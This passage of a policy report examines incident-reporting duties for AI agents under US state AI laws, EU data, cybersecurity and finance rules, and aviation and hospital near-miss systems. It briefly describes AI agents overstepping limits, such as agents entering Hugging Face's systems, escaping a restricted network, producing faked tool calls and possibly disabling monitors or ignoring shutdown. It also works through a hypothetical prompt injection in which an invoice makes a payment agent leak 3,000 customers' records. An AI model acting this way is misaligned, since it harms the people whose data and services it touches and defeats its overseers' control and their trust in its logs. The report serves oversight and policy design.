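Many open models, which anyone can download, fall below the threshold, and the developer of one that exceeds it may never learn of an incident on somebody else's machine. In their memo, Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that freely available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If a criminal released such a worm using a small open model, the three state laws would not require anyone to report it. Matias and Zhang therefore recommend reporting along the whole supply chain, including by deployers, and cheaper ways to report.

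Matias and Zhang's summary of the RAISE Act mentions regular audits, which the amended text does not require. Their objection to the threshold still applies, because the amendment keeps that threshold.

The threshold is also hard for outsiders to check. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the only publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026 were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was known to be a large one. Other developers may well have qualified, but SB 53 does not require them to publish how much computing power they used.

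There is a reasonable case for limiting the duty to the largest developers. California's legislature wanted early warning of dangers from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. New capabilities usually appear first in those systems, and large developers can afford monitoring and investigators. A large developer may also see the same fault at hundreds of customers, so its one report could be more useful than hundreds of separate ones. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might later pose catastrophic risks, which might require another law.

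Newsom argued the opposite in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill. He warned that regulating only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". The same objection applies to the law he signed a year later.

Limiting coverage to large developers makes sense if the aim is to detect catastrophic risks from new models. It is poorly suited to agent incidents in general, which depend at least as much on permissions and deployment as on the model. Extending the 72-hour duty to every business that uses an agent would probably overwhelm the state offices and produce many reports of minor errors, such as misdirected invoices. A better first step would be to require deployers to notify the model's developer, if they can reach one, when an agent enters or damages someone else's system. Users of open models could report directly to the state. All three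 states already accept reports from the public, but their offices are not required to review them.

### Australia and China

*Information Age* reported that Australia's government was planning tighter AI rules by November 2026, after the Medicare breach. To help in a similar case, the rules would have to bind developers based abroad, cover intrusions that expose no patient records, and require direct notice to the affected agency. Copying the US states' definition would not meet any of these requirements.

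China relies on general cybersecurity law. Its national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, require network operators to report sufficiently serious incidents. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report, and most other businesses have four. The duty depends on the damage to networks, data or services, not on whether AI caused it. A Chinese company whose agent brought down its own payment system could have to report within four hours, whatever the size of the model. If an agent made a harmful decision without disrupting a network or compromising data, the measures would probably not apply.

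## Duties under data protection, cybersecurity and finance law

Most companies that deploy agents fall outside the new AI reporting laws, but older laws on personal data, cybersecurity and finance often require them to report incidents. These laws apply to an agent much as they apply to other software or to a careless employee. Some require a report within hours, and several deadlines can start at about the same time.

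These laws generally put the duty on whoever held the data or ran the disrupted service, which may not be the organization that ran the agent. When OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems, any duty to report exposed personal data would have fallen mainly on Hugging Face. If a manufacturer's AI purchasing agent sends €40,000 to the wrong account, the manufacturer probably doesn't have to report it under any of these laws, since no personal data leaked and no service stopped.

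### Four EU laws

The table covers the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR); NIS2, a directive on cybersecurity in important sectors; the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) for finance; and the Cyber Resilience Act for products.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The organisation that decides how the data is used | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours from awareness, where feasible | Data protection authority; also the people affected if the risk is high |
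| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing | An incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month later | National cyber response team or regulator |
| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | A "major" incident involving information technology | 4 hours from classifying it as major, and normally 24 from awareness; two later reports | Financial supervisor |
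| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | An attacker exploits a flaw in the product, or a severe incident affects its security | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, then a final report | National cyber response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, although most of the Act applies only from December 2027. They apply to companies that sell agent software for customers to install, but not to companies that only use it. An agent sold purely as an online service will usually fall outside the Act, though NIS2 may apply to its supplier. If criminals exploit a flaw like EchoLeak in installed software, the manufacturer has 24 hours to send a warning. A demonstration by researchers does not start that deadline, because the Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor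 exploited the flaw.

The GDPR deadline may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package separate from the AI amendments already in force. Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* explains that companies would report breaches only when the risk to people is high, would have 96 hours to do so, and would send reports under several laws through a single EU entry point. The EU's data protection authorities supported the higher threshold and longer deadline in February 2026, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*.

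None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. That position keeps the 96-hour deadline, as Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports, but replaces the single EU entry point with one in each country. The European Parliament has not yet agreed its own position. *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that talks there have paused after a split in the largest political group. Companies should therefore keep planning for a 72-hour deadline and separate reports.

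### Sector and state rules in the United States

The United States has no general counterpart to the GDPR. A company's duties depend on its industry, whether it is listed on a stock exchange, and where the affected people live.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| State breach laws | Someone acquires, or in some states accesses, certain personal information without authorisation | Varies; 30 days in California and New York, often "without unreasonable delay" elsewhere | The people affected, and often the state attorney general |
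| SEC rule (2023), for listed companies | A material cybersecurity incident | 4 business days after the company decides it is material | The public, through a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission |
| Bank regulators' rule (2021) | An incident that materially disrupts banking services, or is reasonably likely to | 36 hours after the bank determines that this has happened | The bank's main federal regulator |
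| Health privacy rules (HIPAA) | A use or disclosure of unsecured health information that the rules forbid, unless the chance of compromise is low | Up to 60 days from discovery; small breaches go to the government once a year | Patients, the health department and sometimes the media |
| CIRCIA, once its rule takes effect | A qualifying cyber incident at a covered critical-infrastructure organisation, or a ransom payment | 72 hours from reasonably believing it occurred; 24 hours after paying | CISA |

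The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) could impose the broadest of these duties, but it doesn't bind companies yet. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that CISA missed an October 2025 deadline to finish the rule and sent it to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The rule was still pending on 10 November, and only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA.

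Two of the deadlines in the table start only when the company itself makes a judgement. A listed company has four business days from deciding that an incident is material, and the SEC requires it to make that decision without unreasonable delay. A bank has 36 hours from determining that a disruption meets the regulators' definition. Since an agent's mistake may look minor until someone has read its logs, weeks could pass before either period begins.

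### A lender's payment agent, hour by hour

Suppose a bank in one EU country lends to 200,000 customers and makes about 2,000 outgoing payments a day, spread evenly over ten hours. It buys its payment agent as an online service. The agent pays out loans and settles suppliers' invoices, so it can read customers' records.

On a Tuesday morning, the agent reads an invoice in which an attacker has hidden instructions. It emails the names, account numbers and loan balances of 3,000 customers to an outside address and halts all outgoing payments for five hours.

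| Time | What happens | Deadline that starts | What the lender must know by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 09:00 | The agent sends the records and stops payments | None, because nobody has noticed | Nothing yet |
| 09:40 | Staff notice that payments have stopped | DORA, 24 hours: Wednesday 09:40 | That an incident is under way |
| 11:30 | Staff classify the incident as major | DORA, 4 hours: 15:30 | Which thresholds the incident has met |
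| 13:00 | Engineers find the email in the agent's log | GDPR, 72 hours: Friday 13:00 | That customers' data has left the bank |
| 14:00 | Payments resume | None | When service returned |
| 15:00 | The lender files its first DORA notice | DORA, 72 hours: Friday 15:00 | Times of detection and classification, how staff found it, which countries it affects, whether a continuity plan is running; the origin, if available |
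| Friday 13:00 | GDPR notice due | None | Roughly how many people and records are involved, likely consequences, measures taken, a contact |
| Friday 15:00 | Second DORA report due | DORA, one month | When it began, the attacker's technique, functions and systems affected, effect on clients' finances, reports to other authorities |
| A month later | Final DORA report due | None | Root causes, how the lender resolved them, costs and losses |

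*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets the DORA deadlines. If a deadline falls on a weekend, some financial firms can wait until noon on the next working day, but banks can't do this for the first two reports.

A companion regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), sets the thresholds for a major incident. The incident must affect critical services, which payments are likely to be, and usually has to meet at least two further thresholds. One is downtime of more than two hours, which the lender passes just after 11:00. Another is disruption to more than 10% of an average day's transactions, which the lender passes just after 10:00, at 200 payments an hour. By 14:00 it has delayed 1,000 payments, half the daily average. Staff could therefore have classified the incident as major soon after 11:00.

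According to DORA Docs' *Incident classification*, once critical services are affected, malicious and unauthorised access that may lead to data losses is enough by itself to make an incident major. Whether a hidden instruction counts as such access is debatable, because the attacker never logged in and the agent used permissions the lender had given it. But the attacker still got the records, so a supervisor would probably give that distinction little weight. The lender needn't settle the question here, because the stoppage meets the thresholds anyway.

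The GDPR deadline starts later, because the lender had no reason at 09:40 to believe that data had leaked. European guidelines treat a company as aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data, and they allow a short investigation first. If the engineers had restarted the agent without reading the log, the lender would have met its DORA deadlines but not discovered the leak.

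The lender files both sets of reports. It can outsource the DORA reports but remains responsible for them. DORA also requires it to tell customers without undue delay if the incident affects their financial interests, and the GDPR requires the same if the risk to them is high. The risk is probably high here, because stolen account numbers and loan balances would help a fraudster pose as the bank. The lender should therefore warn the 3,000 customers on Tuesday afternoon instead of waiting for Friday's form.

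The lender does not have to report under NIS2 because DORA replaces that duty for banks, although a country may require a copy of the DORA report for its cyber response team. The Cyber Resilience Act does not apply because it binds manufacturers, and the lender only uses the agent. The AI Act's high-risk duty is not yet in effect, and it would not cover the agent anyway because making payments is not a listed use. The lender has no duty under the American rules because it has no US customers, operations or listing.

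### The same leak without an attacker

Now suppose the invoice contains nothing unusual. The agent sends the same 3,000 records to a supplier by attaching the wrong file to an email, and it stops payments for the same five hours.

The lender's two main duties still apply. The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the "accidental or unlawful" loss or disclosure of personal data, among other outcomes. European regulators already treat an employee's misdirected email as a breach, and it is hard to see why an agent's should differ. The lender would therefore have a weak argument if it claimed that nobody breached its security because the agent was allowed to read the file and send emails.

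The absence of an attacker can still change the lender's duties. If the supplier is trustworthy and deletes the file unread, the risk may be low enough that the lender only has to record the breach internally. If some risk remains but it isn't high, current law requires the lender to notify the authority, but the Commission's proposal would not.

Under DORA, the presence of an attacker can decide whether an incident is major. If payments had never stopped, the hidden-invoice version could still have been a major incident because of the malicious access. The accidental version would have had to meet two other thresholds, and 3,000 customers are only 1.5% of the lender's total, well below the 10% threshold. Media coverage would meet one threshold and a duration of more than 24 hours would meet another, so a newspaper report could make the same leak reportable.

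| Law | Does the duty survive without an attacker? |
|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes, if the disclosure puts people at risk |
| DORA | Yes in this example, because of the stoppage; probably not for the leak alone |
| NIS2 | Yes, if the incident is serious enough |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The duty to report exploited flaws disappears; the duty to report severe incidents can remain |
| State breach laws | Usually, if an outsider acquired the data |
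| SEC rule | Yes, if the incident is material; the SEC counts accidental exposure |
| Bank regulators' rule | Yes, because it depends on disruption |
| Health privacy rules | Yes, because they depend on a forbidden use or disclosure |
| CIRCIA | Uncertain until the final rule appears |

Most of these laws therefore cover accidental errors by an agent. The larger gap is harm that involves neither disclosure nor disruption. If the lender's agent used accurate records to refuse loans unfairly, the refusals might break data protection or discrimination law, but without a security breach the 72-hour reporting period would never start.

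American state laws also raise the question of whether an AI agent counts as an "agent" of a business. California, for example, exempts information that "an employee or agent" of a business acquires in good faith for the business's purposes, provided that nobody misuses it or discloses it further. The drafters meant a person acting for the company, but the wording leaves room for argument, and a company could claim the exemption if an AI agent opened records it didn't need and passed them to nobody.

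### One record for several reports

The lender can prepare all its reports from one internal record if the record contains dated facts and leaves their legal classification for later. The fields suggested earlier for a first report would cover most of what the authorities ask for. The lender would need to add the services affected, the number of delayed payments, the categories of personal data and its own costs.

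It can't simply copy one report into another, because the same question has different answers.

| Question | GDPR notice | DORA reports |
|---|---|---|
| How many people? | The 3,000 whose records left | The same 3,000, plus customers who could not receive or make payments |
| When did the lender know? | 13:00, when engineers found the leak | 09:40 for detection, 11:30 for classification |
| How long did it last? | As long as outsiders could use the data | Five hours of downtime, or longer if a backlog remained |
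| What was the harm? | Consequences for customers, such as fraud | Disruption to services, effects on clients, and the lender's costs |

Even the five hours could be disputed. Under the European Commission's rules, if an outage still delays work after the service returns, the downtime continues until the firm has finished that work. If the lender cleared its backlog at 17:00, the reportable downtime would be eight hours. When the lender calculates its costs to test whether an incident is major, it must ignore any money it recovers, but it must report recoveries separately at the end.

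Differences like these are legitimate, but an unexplained one can look like concealment. The lender's second DORA report covers what it has told other authorities, so a supervisor may well compare the reports. One person should be responsible for the record, save a copy of each report and note why the figures differ. If engineers later find that 4,200 records left the bank, that person can correct every report at once.

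The record is also useful for faults too small to report alone. DORA treats repeated incidents as one major incident if they share an apparent root cause, happen at least twice in six months and together meet the thresholds. All but the smallest firms must check for this every month. If the lender's agent stopped payments for 70 minutes in March and again in May, the stoppages would together exceed two hours, but staff would notice this only if they had recorded the cause of each.

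### What the supplier's contract must secure

The lender in the example could read the log that revealed the leak. Many deployers depend on the agent's supplier for such a log, and the supplier may in turn depend on the company that trained the model. The deployer's contract with the supplier therefore has to ensure that it can get the facts that the reports will require.

| Term | What to ask for | What it prevents |
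|---|---|---|
| Notice | A warning within 12 hours of suspecting an incident, without waiting to establish the cause | Customers remain unwarned while the supplier investigates |
| Logs | A copy within 24 hours, with the time of every action; no deletion during an incident | The lender can't tell whose records left |
| Cooperation | A contact available day and night, and help with authorities' questions at an agreed price | The final report has no root cause |
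| Changes | Notice of new model versions and altered instructions | Engineers overlook an update that caused the fault |
| Disclosure | Permission to pass the supplier's information to authorities | A confidentiality clause delays a report |
| Subcontractors | The same duties for the model's developer and tool suppliers | The supplier has no records to hand over |

The law requires suppliers to provide some incident reporting and help. The GDPR requires a supplier that handles personal data for a lender to report a breach to the lender without undue delay. DORA requires contracts for technology services to oblige the supplier to help during an incident, free or at a price agreed beforehand, and to cooperate with the authorities. In the United States, the bank regulators' rule requires service providers to notify a bank as soon as possible about an incident that materially disrupts, or is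 reasonably likely to materially disrupt, their services to the bank for four hours or more. A five-hour stoppage would probably qualify, but a leak of 3,000 records that disrupted no services would not.

A duty to report a breach "without undue delay" is too vague to rely on. Under the European guidelines, the lender becomes aware of a breach at its supplier when the supplier tells it. If the supplier took ten days, the lender could still notify the authority on time thirteen days after the supplier discovered the breach, and its customers would have been exposed to fraud for most of that time. A fixed number of hours in the contract would rule out such a delay. Twelve hours is reasonable for a warning that gives only the service involved and whom to call.

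A small lender may have little power to change a large supplier's standard terms, but it can route the agent's emails and payments through its own gateway and keep the log. Although the log won't show why the agent acted, it will show what the agent sent out, which is most of the information needed for the first reports.

### One form or several

Companies want fewer reports, for good reason. The lender's engineers would spend part of Tuesday afternoon filling in a form while they were still looking for the cause. In the United States, a utility may have to report one incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026). Authorities would also gain from shared reporting, because a data protection authority and a bank supervisor that never compare their reports may each see only part of an incident. The Commission's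 slogan for its single entry point is "report once, share many", according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*.

A shared portal would not achieve this by itself. The lender could send everything to one address and still owe a DORA notice on Tuesday and a GDPR notice on Friday, and have to count different people for each. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026), a collection of member states' comments, cites a paper in which six countries, including Germany and France, argue that a single entry point doesn't solve the problem of differing rules. They preferred to harmonise the rules and create an information point for companies. Their position is stronger, because the differing deadlines and definitions cause more work than the number of websites. The member states' position partly follows it. White, in *EU member states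 finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, describes provisions towards a common framework for notifications, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) adds that the EU-level information point remains.

Harmonising the rules too far would cause problems because each authority needs different information. A data protection authority needs to know whose data leaked and what could happen to them. A bank supervisor needs to know which services failed and whether other banks are at risk, while a cyber response team wants the attacker's addresses and methods within hours. A single short form would probably omit something each of them needs, and including everything would make it slow to complete in an emergency.

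The best compromise is a short set of common questions, with extra questions that appear only when relevant. The EDPB's *Template for personal data breach notification* (2026), from the board of EU data protection authorities, already collects some information only when necessary. The EDPB adopted it in June 2026 but has not yet decided when authorities will start using it. DLA Piper (2026) expects that it could streamline reporting but also create new complexity for businesses. Authorities could add finance and cybersecurity questions to such a template and ask them only when relevant.

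Incident reporting forms also need a branch for AI agents. On CISA's new form, as Mascellino describes it, organizations state whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. The lender could perhaps put the hidden invoice under social engineering, but an agent attaching the wrong file fits none of the four categories. The European Commission's proposed entry point similarly did not include AI incident reports, according to Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification*. Two extra questions, on whether an AI agent took the action and where its instructions came from, would let authorities find agent incidents among the thousands of ordinary breach reports they already receive.

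## Near-miss reporting in aviation and medicine, and protection for reporters

Most of the duties described so far begin only after an agent has caused harm or exposed data. Aviation authorities also collect reports of mistakes that ended safely, and they protect the people who send them. Hospitals have tried something similar, but their reporting systems have missed much of the harm to patients.

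### A crash that another crew had narrowly escaped

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that the crew had misunderstood an air traffic control clearance and descended to 1,800 feet too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain, according to NASA (2021). United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other pilots.

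Linda Connell, a former director of NASA's reporting system, told the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) that the airline had also informed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation. She said the FAA had not known what to do with the information.

The FAA opened its own reporting programme in 1975, but received no reports in the first six months. The pilots' union told the FAA that pilots would not confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, and proposed that NASA receive the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), run by NASA and funded by the FAA, opened in April 1976. The FAA's deputy administrator had also insisted on strong immunity for reporters, so it is hard to tell how much of the system's success came from the immunity rather than the change of recipient.

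### What happens to a report

Suppose an airline pilot misreads a clearance and levels off 1,000 feet too low. The controller notices, no other aircraft is nearby, and everyone lands safely. The pilot, the controller, a flight attendant, a mechanic or anyone else can report the mistake to ASRS online or by post, according to FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021).

NASA's staff first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, they forward it with the reporter's name still attached. Reports of crimes go to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents go to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board. Every other report stays confidential.

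According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and staff combine reports of the same event into one record. If a report reveals a hazard, the analysts can alert an organisation that can fix it, leaving out identifying details. They study some reports more closely and may phone the reporter with questions before coding the event.

NASA then returns the stamped top strip of the form, which carries the reporter's name and address, as proof of filing. It keeps no copy of the strip, and staff destroy the original report. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the database, according to FAA's *Business Rules*. The public can search those reports through NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, which contains the reporters' own accounts with identifying details removed. NASA does not check the accounts against other evidence, so they are better for discovering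 hazards than for establishing what happened on a particular flight.

The pilot in the example gets two kinds of protection. The FAA will not ask NASA for the report or use it in an enforcement case. But the FAA may learn of the mistake from the controller and open a case anyway. It can then find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

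- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when he or she should have known about it.

This immunity is narrow, because the violation can still go on the pilot's record and the policy doesn't mention lawsuits. It still gives pilots a good reason to report, since someone else has often seen the mistake already, and a pilot who stays silent may face a penalty that a ten-minute form would have prevented.

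### Volumes and results

ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports. It received about 400 a month at first and now usually receives more than 10,000 a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846, including 4,695 from airline and air-taxi pilots and 266 from controllers. NASA issued 36 alerts that month. It has issued more than 8,150 since 1976, or about one for every 280 reports.

NASA cannot order repairs, but the organizations that receive its alerts often make them. After a 2023 alert about confusing markings, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. Another alert led the FAA to find that two of its charts showed different directions for a holding pattern, in which aircraft circle while they wait. Without a reporting system, a crew that noticed one of these small faults and landed safely might have told nobody outside the airline.

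The number of reports is a poor measure of danger. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet. In 2023 it received more than 100,000, which NASA took as a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. That is plausible, but more flights or more mistakes could also have raised the total. NASA acknowledges that nobody can count the accidents the system has prevented. The best evidence that ASRS works is therefore the specific corrections it has led to and its contribution to wider changes, such as the 1981 rule against non-essential conversation in the cockpit during critical phases of flight.

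### Compulsory reports with protection

The European Union's Regulation 376/2014 makes mandatory some reports that are voluntary under ASRS. Pilots, engineers, controllers and ground staff must report listed types of events that may pose a significant risk, including near collisions, within 72 hours. They normally report to their employer, which has another 72 hours to inform the authority. They can report anything else through a voluntary system. If the employer identifies a safety risk when it analyses the report, it must send the authority its preliminary results within 30 days of the original report and, in principle, its final results within three months.

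People who must report their own mistakes need protection from the consequences. Under EU law, authorities may not open proceedings over an inadvertent violation they know about only from a report, unless national criminal law provides otherwise. They may not use the report against the reporter in disciplinary or administrative proceedings, and employers may not punish the reporter for its contents. People lose these protections for wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk. The EU term for this balance is "just culture". National law still governs injured people's right to sue.

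The two systems would treat the pilot in the example differently. In the United States, the pilot can avoid a penalty by filing a report, even if the controller has already told the FAA. In the EU, the controller must also report the event, and protection also covers people mentioned in a report. The authority could therefore open a case over this inadvertent mistake only if it also learned of the mistake outside the reporting system, such as from an inspection. Even then, it could not use either report against the pilot in disciplinary or administrative proceedings.

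The EU's central database received just over 200,000 reports in 2015 and 291,458 in 2019. In its evaluation of the regulation, the European Commission (2021) found that reporting had risen faster than a forecast based on earlier trends and air traffic. Reports were also about 10% more complete. The Commission could not establish that the regulation had reduced accidents. Many countries do not separate compulsory from voluntary reports, so it is unclear which kind accounts for the growth.

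Protection for reporters worked less well than the reporting itself. Eleven EU member states had failed to designate a body to enforce it, and only 4 of 31 people at an industry workshop knew whether their country had one. Reporters also heard little back, and 23 of 25 industry representatives said it was unclear what happened to reports after authorities received them. A regulator that copies the EU's deadlines for AI companies should probably also budget for replies to reporters.

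### What hospitals missed

In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department published *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*. Doctors had reviewed the medical records of a random sample of Medicare patients discharged in October 2008 and identified cases where care had harmed the patient. The inspector general then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems contained those cases, and found that the systems had captured an estimated 14% of them.

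This design is much stronger than a staff survey because the doctors found the harm independently of the reports. But it covers only Medicare patients, most of whom are over 65, and it measures only harm, so it doesn't show what share of near misses the hospitals captured.

Hospital administrators said staff would not have considered 62% of the 293 harmful events reportable. They said another 25% were events that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Fear may explain some of the second group, but it is a less likely explanation for the first, where better definitions of what to report would probably help more than immunity. Staff reported 40 of the events, hospitals investigated 28, and only five led to a change in policy or practice.

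The inspector general repeated the study with patients from October 2018. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) reports that the share of harm events hospitals missed had fallen to about half, though the comparison is rough because the patients were different. Staff still often did not regard an event as harm, and few of the captured events led to improvements.

Searching records can find far more harmful events than waiting for reports. In a 2011 paper in *Health Affairs*, Classen and colleagues compared three methods of finding such events, using the records of 795 patients at three US hospitals. In one method, the "trigger tool", reviewers scan a patient's record for clues, such as a dose of antidote, and then check whether something went wrong. The trigger tool found 354 (90%) of the 393 harmful events that the study identified, while staff reports found four.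 The total excludes events that all three methods missed, so 90% overstates the trigger tool's success, but those missed events can't explain the gap between 354 and four.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another reason for medicine's poor results, according to CSET, is that voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

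### Which features suit agents

Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine safety-critical US industries and compared systems on seven dimensions. The table applies those dimensions to aviation, and its last column gives a suggested version for near misses involving agents.

| Dimension | ASRS | EU aviation rules | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning | Learning | Learning, with enforcement kept separate |
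| Who reports, and to whom | Anyone, to NASA | Staff, to their employer and then an authority | Companies, their staff and the public, to a body that cannot fine them |
| Type of incident | Safety | Mainly safety | Safety and security, because the cause is often unclear at first |
| How far the risk developed | Hazards and near misses | Hazards, near misses and accidents | Hazards and near misses; harm goes to regulators |
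| Compulsory or voluntary | Voluntary | Both | Compulsory for a short list of events, voluntary for the rest |
| Anonymity | Confidential, then anonymous | Confidential | Confidential, with names removed before publication |
| What follows | Alerts, a database, research | Analysis, repairs, an annual review | Alerts to others at risk, and checks that repairs happened |

Wei and Heim find that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals call for opposite designs. Someone who expects a fine has a reason to report as little as possible. Wei and Heim see advantages in sending reports to a body that isn't a regulator, partly because a regulator may not want reports that make its own work look bad. Hoefer explains that the federal guidance on agents invites companies to share near misses with NIST, NSA and CISA. Of the three, NIST is closest to NASA's role in aviation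 reporting, since it sets standards and does not punish companies.

A reporting system needs more than an independent recipient. NASA also runs a confidential system for railways, modelled on ASRS, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI. Developers compete intensely and are reluctant to share technical details, their models cause harm in many industries at once, and AI workers have almost no unions to help run a scheme.

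#### Logs in place of witnesses

Aviation protects reporters largely because pilots who fear losing their licences may say nothing. An AI agent has no licence to lose, and its activity log records a blocked payment or a refused login whether or not anyone reports it. Developers can therefore use something like the hospitals' trigger tool. Software could flag every log in which an agent tried to use a credential nobody gave it, and a person could review a sample. Anthropic found four incidents by searching its logs.

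Even with logs, fear can affect reporting, because people decide whether to search them and what to do with the results. An engineer may hesitate to delay a product launch, and a lawyer may prefer not to create a list of failures. The logs can also be wrong, like the Hugging Face transcripts that contained faked tool calls. Still, a regulator could ask how a company searches its logs, which is easier to check than whether its staff feel free to speak.

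#### Thousands of near misses

Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses in healthcare happen up to 300 times as often as harm. At the upper figure, a company whose agents cause ten harmful incidents a year would have about 3,000 near misses. The ratio could be far higher for agents, because a permission check may block the same action thousands of times.

ASRS handles more than 10,000 reports a month by reading all of them quickly and studying a minority closely. Agent reports would also need grouping. If a bank's fraud check blocks the same purchasing agent's payments to an unapproved account 4,000 times in a month, an analyst needs only one report with the cause, the count, the total number of payments and a few full logs. An unfamiliar event deserves its own report even if it happened once, because rare events are the easiest to overlook in a total.

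GovAI recommends mandatory near-miss reports that cover models during training, evaluation and internal use. Such a duty needs a clearer test than "could have caused harm", such as the published list of reportable events in European aviation law. A list for agents might include entering an outside organisation's system without permission, disabling a monitor, and continuing to act after a shutdown command. If the list also included escape from a restricted network, OpenAI would have had to report what its staff saw in late May, without anyone having to predict the attack on Hugging Face. Ordinary blocked actions could be reported only in the periodic totals.

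#### A company as the reporter

A pilot who reports a mistake mainly risks a penalty from the FAA. A company also risks lawsuits, lost customers and a lower share price, and an FAA-style penalty waiver would not protect it from any of these. The FAA's condition of no violations in five years would also suit companies badly, because one developer may run millions of agents, and a single early violation would leave it without protection for years.

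Removing names also protects AI companies less than it protects pilots. Tens of thousands of pilots could have written a report about a misread clearance, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models. Anyone who followed the news in 2026 would have recognised OpenAI in an anonymous account of agents sharing a message board. The European Commission noticed a similar problem in small aviation companies, where colleagues could tell from the events in a report who had written it. Publishing reports in batches, after a delay, would help a little.

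The biggest difference from aviation is that an AI company may be the only one that knows about its near miss. A pilot reports a mistake partly because the controller saw it. If an agent tries and fails to disable its monitor on a developer's own computers, the developer can keep quiet at almost no risk. Immunity from a penalty gives little incentive to a company that doesn't expect to be caught, so a voluntary scheme will probably attract companies that are already careful. Inspections of logs, or penalties for hiding a listed event, would give less careful companies a reason to report.

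### The dispute over safe harbours

A safe harbour is a legal promise, within stated limits, not to use a prompt, candid report to punish the reporter. GovAI recommends that governments pilot one for frontier AI developers.

One argument for protecting reporters is that a candid report can be used against them. Hoefer points out that an account of which safeguards failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew would help prevent the next incident, but would also help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what the company knew and when. The disclaimer of wrongdoing in the EU's Code of Practice would not stop either from using those facts. The US states exempt reports from public-records requests, which keeps them from journalists but not necessarily from courts.

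Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. The survey measured only what physicians expected to do, and the inspector general's work suggests that many hospital incidents went unreported for reasons that had little to do with fear. Legal risk probably matters more at a large company, where lawyers may review a report before it leaves the company. Wei and Heim also cite research suggesting that firms worried about lawsuits may keep fewer records, which would damage investigations as well as reporting.

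Critics object that immunity would shield negligence. A developer could run a dangerous test with poor safeguards, report what happened, and then claim immunity. Companies have exploited weak reporting rules before. When US road-safety rules were unclear about which documents carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed and gave misleading answers, and one later recalled vehicles for the faults it had disputed. Some state laws did not require companies to report breaches of encrypted data, and companies used this exemption even when the thief had also taken the decryption key.

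Some evidence also suggests that accountability improves safety. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, who found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%. Complaints about breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the encryption loophole. A safe harbour that removed all fear of enforcement could reduce some of that benefit.

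The objection is persuasive against broad immunity but much weaker against a safe harbour limited to near misses, which by definition harm nobody and so usually leave no victim to compensate. Existing laws already contain most of the necessary limits.

| Question | Possible rule for agents | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Which events? | Near misses only | The FAA excludes accidents |
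| How soon? | Within 72 hours of discovery | EU aviation rules |
| What is protected? | The report and the company's analysis, but not the underlying logs | US patient safety law |
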